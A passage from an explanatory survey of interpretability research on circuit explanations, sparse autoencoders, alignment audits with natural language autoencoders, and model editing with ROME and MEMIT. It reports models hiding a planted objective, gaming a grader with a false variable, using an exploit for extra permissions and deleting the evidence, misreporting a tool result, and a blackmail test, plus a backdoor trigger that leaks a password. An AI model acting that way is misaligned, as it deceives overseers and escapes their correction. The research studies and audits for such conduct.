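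The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

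In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

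These networks are very small, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so they might also have fewer explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

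Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

This comparison is reassuring for XOR, because the function has only four possible inputs and every surviving explanation gets all four right. It is less reassuring for a language model, where researchers can test an explanation on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and two explanations that agree on those might disagree on others. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including showing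 that whatever an explanation leaves out has no effect.

### Three accounts of the same network

Rival explanations have also arisen in practice. Three research teams studied small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to compute.

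Chughtai, Chan and Nanda gave the first account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They proposed that the network internally multiplies matrices that each represent a rearrangement. The product of two of these matrices represents the combined rearrangement.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed a quite different explanation of the same networks. On this account, each neuron checks whether the answer has a coarse property, such as moving the second object to the fourth place. If the answer lacks that property, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers that lack it. The network finds the right answer by combining many such checks.

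Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. In Wu and Jaburi's account, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and the network has a neuron for each pair of vectors. In the most common case for S₅, the set has five vectors, which gives 25 pairs.

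Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix representation much more often than another of the same size, but their account didn't explain why. Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of neurons each kind needs, which is at least 25 for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts against the standard that somebody who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They turned the explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran these on 100 networks trained on S₅. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy, 100%. The program for the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The program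 for Stander and colleagues' explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation left a central step of the computation unexplained, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from it either.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks that had no guarantee and found that many of them lacked the structure the explanation described. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. Failing to get a guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than getting one is for it, because the explanation may have been translated into a program incorrectly.

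The causal experiments that Stander and colleagues used to support their account had not exposed its gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that could not work in the way the account describes, and the results still appeared to support it. Such an experiment can refute a wrong explanation, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Three careful teams have explained only about half of these networks, which have a single hidden layer, so a convincing explanation of a language model deserves some suspicion.

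### A practical test

SAEs could still be useful even if their features are not the ones the model uses. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compares SAEs with a simpler tool for detecting when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful.

The simpler tool was a linear probe, which learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The alternative was a probe that could use only one or a few SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data, because having only a few meaningful concepts to use should give it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

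They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts for a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

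The linear probe was nearly perfect on every dataset. On the unfamiliar set, it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar data but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

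The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes performed worse than a probe on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar data.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned to look for question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such accidental patterns, but they do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

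Another interpretability researcher replied that the experiment tested a claim about classifiers more than a claim about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, which splits activations into all the right concepts, might not produce a better classifier if the classifier can use only a few of them, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts. On this view, a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those a classifier should ignore.

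The reply is good, and Smith and colleagues partly anticipated it. They wrote that they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But a developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples should still use the linear probe, whatever the reason for its advantage.

### What a full explanation would cost

Training one SAE takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single A100, a type of graphics processor common in AI research. At that rate, training one SAE for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take about 13 days on the same processor. Larger models and larger SAEs need more compute, and researchers may have to repeat some of the training when the model's use changes, as Smith and colleagues did for chat.

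Understanding the results takes much more work. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work, to produce only a list of labels. Language models can write the labels instead, but then people have to trust a process whose scores barely differed between trained features and partly random ones.

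Searching for circuits scales worst. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose which to keep. With hidden layers of five neurons, it has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion choices. Even at this size, Méloux and colleagues had to skip the densest circuits. On larger models, researchers use shortcuts that find one good circuit but don't show how many others exist.

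### Full reverse engineering or useful partial tools

These results have sharpened a disagreement about what mechanistic interpretability should achieve. The ambitious programme aims for a complete or nearly complete account of how a model works. Its supporters hope to list all the concepts a model uses and check the list for dangerous ones, which would solve the problem of the 30% audit. Wu and colleagues similarly say that rigorous knowledge of how a model works should yield a guarantee about its performance.

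In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from this goal towards what they call pragmatic interpretability. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations with few features. They thought they had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent.

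Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and use the simplest method that solves it. They advise picking another task if success would not be evidence of progress towards the real goal. They argue that the field's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seems far off. They do not dismiss the ambitious programme, and they accept that it might work with more time and investment.

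One critic of this approach objected that nobody can predict which research will lead to a breakthrough. Newton and Darwin, the critic argued, could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had pursued only what promised results within ten years. The critic also worried that much of AI safety research no longer even tries to solve misalignment. Others answered that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one.

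Part of the disagreement concerns which failures matter most. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect problems that somebody has already thought of. If the main danger is a behaviour nobody has anticipated, researchers need a method that can discover new concepts, and a proxy task with labelled data will tend to understate the value of such a method. Smith and colleagues themselves regard exploration as one of the more promising uses of SAEs, but discovering some unexpected concepts is much easier than showing that none remain.

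For now, the pragmatic programme has the better evidence. Its methods can find particular problems and help fix them, and researchers can measure whether they do. But these methods cannot show a developer that a model contains no deception circuit. Only something close to the ambitious programme could show this, and so far that programme's strongest guarantees cover about half of a set of networks with one hidden layer.

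## What reading internal states has added to safety audits

Before a developer releases a model, its safety team looks for hidden or unintended behaviour, a process called alignment auditing. The team puts the model in simulated situations where it could do harm, examines what it does and tries to explain anything odd. The developer then publishes the main findings in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

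Most of the evidence in an audit is behavioural, but internal evidence can add to it. It can suggest why a model did something strange, which matters because the same cause may produce other behaviour that nobody has tested. It can also indicate whether the model recognised that it was being tested. If it did, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will treat real users.

### A model with a planted objective

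It is hard to measure how well an audit works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore had a "red team" train a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. Four "blue teams", who did not know the objective, then investigated the model. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

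The objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during RLHF. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of the model acquired it. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and, more harmfully, an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

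*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

The training documents described the secret in plain words, which weakens the case for internal evidence. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave some of them an SAE. Those agents succeeded only when the SAE had been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating data. A real model could acquire a bad motive without any document describing it, so a better test is whether auditors can find the motive from the model alone.

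### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The activation verbaliser turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and include a placeholder token in the prompt. They replace the token's embedding with the activation, rescaled to a suitable size, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets about the activation.

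The activation reconstructor does the reverse. It keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. It reads the description without access to the original text, and a learned linear map turns its last internal state into a guess at the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser generates two descriptions of it. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the first, an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and (1, 0) from the second, an error of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to generate descriptions like the first, which has the smaller error. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets.

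Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as explained variance (FVE), the same measure that researchers use for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here L is the average loss, E is an average over activations and h̄ is the mean activation.

Training from scratch doesn't work well, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then train both halves of the NLA on activations paired with these summaries. After the warm start, the NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

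The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy the original text. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser sometimes quoted the text but couldn't copy all of it, because descriptions were limited to under 500 tokens and the training passages were longer.

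### Two puzzles in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

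The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made them suspect that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

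This is some of the best evidence for NLAs because people could check the resulting discovery without trusting the descriptions. But the audit may not have needed an NLA, since a researcher who saw Russian answers to English questions might have searched the training data for this kind of mismatch.

In the second puzzle, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run some code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

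The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer, a less alarming explanation than a plan to deceive the user. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers read this as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to hide it. An attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

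### Reasoning about graders

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for motives that a model does not write down. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable that falsely indicated it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead that grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

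*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarises two further findings from Anthropic's system cards. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

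These cases differ in how much the internal evidence added. The Mythos Preview transcripts showed the false variable and the deleted evidence, so the descriptions mainly supplied a motive for conduct that already looked bad. The Opus 4.8 transcripts didn't mention grading, so conclusions about those cases depend much more on whether the descriptions are right.

### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

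The same problem arises when researchers ask whether a model detects that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

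Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this description against a known answer. Instead, they changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and measured whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens in the model's responses, and a grading model marked the transcript "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

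The first comparison was between 16 evaluations and transcripts from real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. It was 4% (2 of 50) in internal coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

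The control conversations are essential because a transcript is counted as showing awareness if even one of its 50 descriptions does. If the procedure wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. A rate of 26% is well above that, but a rate of 6% might consist mostly of false positives.

Next, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector for "being tested" to its activations or subtracting it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it. This shows that the verbaliser can detect the concept when researchers insert it, but it is weaker evidence that the model forms the belief by itself.

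Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, the three results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to recognising a test. They do not give the probability that a model holds this belief, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens next to the written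 suspicion did not mention it.

### How far to believe a description

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

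People can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model was thinking, and the heuristics they use for texts might not work there. Barez and colleagues add that a verbaliser may work out what the original text was and then infer a plausible explanation from it. They report that recent studies have found this failure to be severe and common in existing verbalisers. The resulting description could seem to offer insight into the model while containing only what a thoughtful reader would have guessed from the transcript.

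Interventions provide better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing the carrot couplet used in the earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. This steered the rhyme only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

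The effect of a second intervention is harder to explain as the edit simply inserting a word into the model's output. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not specify which number to choose. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

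Most descriptions are never tested this way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users judge NLAs mainly by how well they reconstruct activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines what this score can miss by having a monitor model compare the true account of an activation with rival accounts. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of those against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%.

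The training objective helps explain this. To reconstruct an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, and it can do so even if it gets the activation's role wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with the interventions on the Dallas prompt, which could have shown that the explanation was wrong. A description that mentions deception might reconstruct an activation well because the conversation is about deception, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

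It is unclear whether further training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate on Claude models, but Lek, Xia and colleagues found an increase on three families of open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). Lek, Xia and colleagues propose having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one, and report that this limits the increase.

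Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague, so the researchers limited it to a short final phase. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the remedy did not directly train the claims that matter most in an audit.

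They also found that better reconstruction could make an NLA less useful. On two tests, performance improved early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. In one of these, the NLA had to reveal how the model solved a mathematics problem without writing out its working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because the verbaliser has limited space, it may drop information useful to an auditor in favour of details that help the reconstructor.

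### Auditors with and without the tools

To measure whether NLAs help auditors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted objective. Their auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. The researchers trained the NLA and an SAE only on general text, which contained none of the invented documents.

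According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases".

This is an improvement on the original game, where the team without data failed. But even with an NLA, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs. The NLA helped it connect the model's habits to a common motive, but not find significantly more of those habits. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

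An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they might tell a model to act like a pirate, give the oracle the resulting activations and ask how the model will behave. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle could answer "What is the secret word?"

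The danger is that the oracle may infer things that the model never did. For example, a model might represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference from those facts itself.

*AuditBench* tests oracles and other tools on a wider set of secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to stop the model disclosing it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right.

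| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read the target model's internal states. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, and the agent reads the results. Text completion has the target continue raw text, sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer.

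Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average. Ordinary chat exposed one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. An SAE exposed it in 8 runs and an activation oracle in 14, but assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each exposed it in 15.

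Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents often failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better auditors might therefore get more out of the same tools. The benchmark predates Anthropic's paper on NLAs and did not test them.

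All these games use planted secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make the secrets easier to find than problems that arose naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

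Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also question an activation oracle, read NLA descriptions or look up SAE features. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either model tested, and the result held for agents from three companies.

The tools changed some of the agents' answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit changed. But they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect, so the agents had to guess at the connection.

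The task was narrower than an audit, and Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents run their own experiments. A human auditor can, as the researchers did when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The Karvonen result therefore does not contradict the language-switching case, where an NLA suggested a cause and people then tested it. It does make it risky to use an untested description in a system card to explain a model's behaviour.

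## How model editing rewrites what a network stores

When an audit finds a problem in a model, the developer can retrain the model on better data, but this is slow and expensive. Model editing tries to fix the problem by changing only a limited set of weights.

In alignment work, an edit might correct a false belief, remove a dangerous concept such as how to make explosives, or change a tendency such as giving in to users. Barez and colleagues describe a web service whose model reveals the administrator's password whenever a prompt begins with a secret trigger. An edit could break the link between the trigger and the password, but the editor would have to know the trigger first. Editing would therefore not have helped a tester who had never set off the sleeper agent's hidden behaviour. Attackers can use the same methods to insert a false belief, and Barez and colleagues warn that more precise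 methods make such tampering harder to detect.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most editing methods change the second weight matrix, W, of an MLP block, also called a feed-forward layer. On the memory view, the earlier steps of the block produce a key k, which represents the subject of the text, and W retrieves the value v associated with it:

v = Wk

These keys are different from the keys in attention. If the subject is the Space Needle, the value is a vector that encodes the model's stored information about it, including its location in Seattle. The MLP adds this vector to the residual stream, and later attention layers copy the relevant part to the position where the model generates its answer.

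The matrix W works as a memory to the extent that WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the matching values. W has no separate entry for each pair, so to change one pair, an editor has to change numbers that all the other pairs also use.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested the memory view by trying to write new facts into a model. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find which layers to change.

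Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt with random noise instead of swapping in a different subject. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore one activation at a time to its clean value and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise reduced the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of one MLP recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of an attention layer recovered only 1.6. So the model seems to retrieve facts in the MLPs of its middle layers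 when it processes the last token of the name.

These are averages over many facts, and the editing method uses one default layer for all of them. The default is layer 6 in the model GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which questions whether tracing shows where to edit.

### Writing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues called their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. Suppose an editor wants to change a model so that it outputs "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. ROME needs a key for the Space Needle, a value that represents "in Paris", and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

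To find the key, k\*, the researchers put each of 50 short random texts before the subject's name and run the model on the result. They average the inputs to W at the last token of the name, so that the key depends less on the words before the name.

To find the value, v\*, they search for a vector z that produces the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. Leaving out the random texts, which they use here too, v\* is the z that minimises

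−log P_z(o\* | p) + D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here o\* is the new answer, "Paris", p is the prompt about the Space Needle's location, and P_z is the model's probability when z replaces the MLP's output. The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The second compares the model's predictions with and without the replacement on a different prompt p′, "Space Needle is a". D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so this term discourages a z that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris but also stops it from predicting that the Space Needle is a tower.

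No weights have changed so far. The last step replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the value that the old matrix returns for the Space Needle, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction the edit has to make. C is KKᵀ, a table of how strongly the keys use each direction and combination of directions. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly. Among all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ changes the values of the keys in K least, measured by total squared error.

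### Why other facts move

For any other key k, the formula gives

W′k = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Every key therefore receives the same correction, multiplied by a number s that depends on how much the key overlaps with k\*. For k\* itself, s is 1.

A two-dimensional memory is enough to show the effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let k\* be (1, 0) and v\* be (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and s is the first coordinate of the key.

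| Key | Value before the edit | s | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related subject | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds and does not affect the unrelated subject. But if the third key represents another landmark in Seattle, that landmark also receives 80% of the correction meant for the Space Needle. This would not happen if every subject's key were perpendicular to all the others, but a layer has too few dimensions for that. Related subjects also probably have similar keys, because the model processes them similarly.

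C reduces the problem in a real model. It is large along directions that many keys use, so its inverse shrinks the edit along those directions and shifts it towards directions that ordinary text rarely uses. This protects common keys on average but does not guarantee that any particular one is protected.

### Three measures of an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three measures. *Efficacy* is how often the edited model prefers the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. *Generalisation* is how often it does so on paraphrases of that prompt. *Specificity* is how often its answers about facts the edit should not have touched stay the same.

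Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure all three. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact for the editor to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). To test specificity, they also gave each record questions about similar subjects that share the old answer, which should stay the same after the edit. They found that an older dataset, zsRE, was too easy a test of specificity because its questions were about randomly chosen facts, which an edit is unlikely to disturb.

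These are the results for 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL, with ROME inserting one fact at a time:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the new fact but damaged most neighbouring facts. Limiting the size of the change protected those facts, but the model then often lost the new fact when the prompt was reworded. Only ROME did well at both protecting neighbouring facts and retaining the new one across rewordings. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

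The scores are easier to achieve than they look, because an edit counts as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. By this measure, even the unedited model scores 22.2%. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

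### Many edits at once

A developer who finds one outdated fact will usually find thousands. Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which inserts a whole batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those of the facts to preserve. MEMIT looks for the change Δ to a layer's matrix that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

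The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the old ones. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so researchers typically estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

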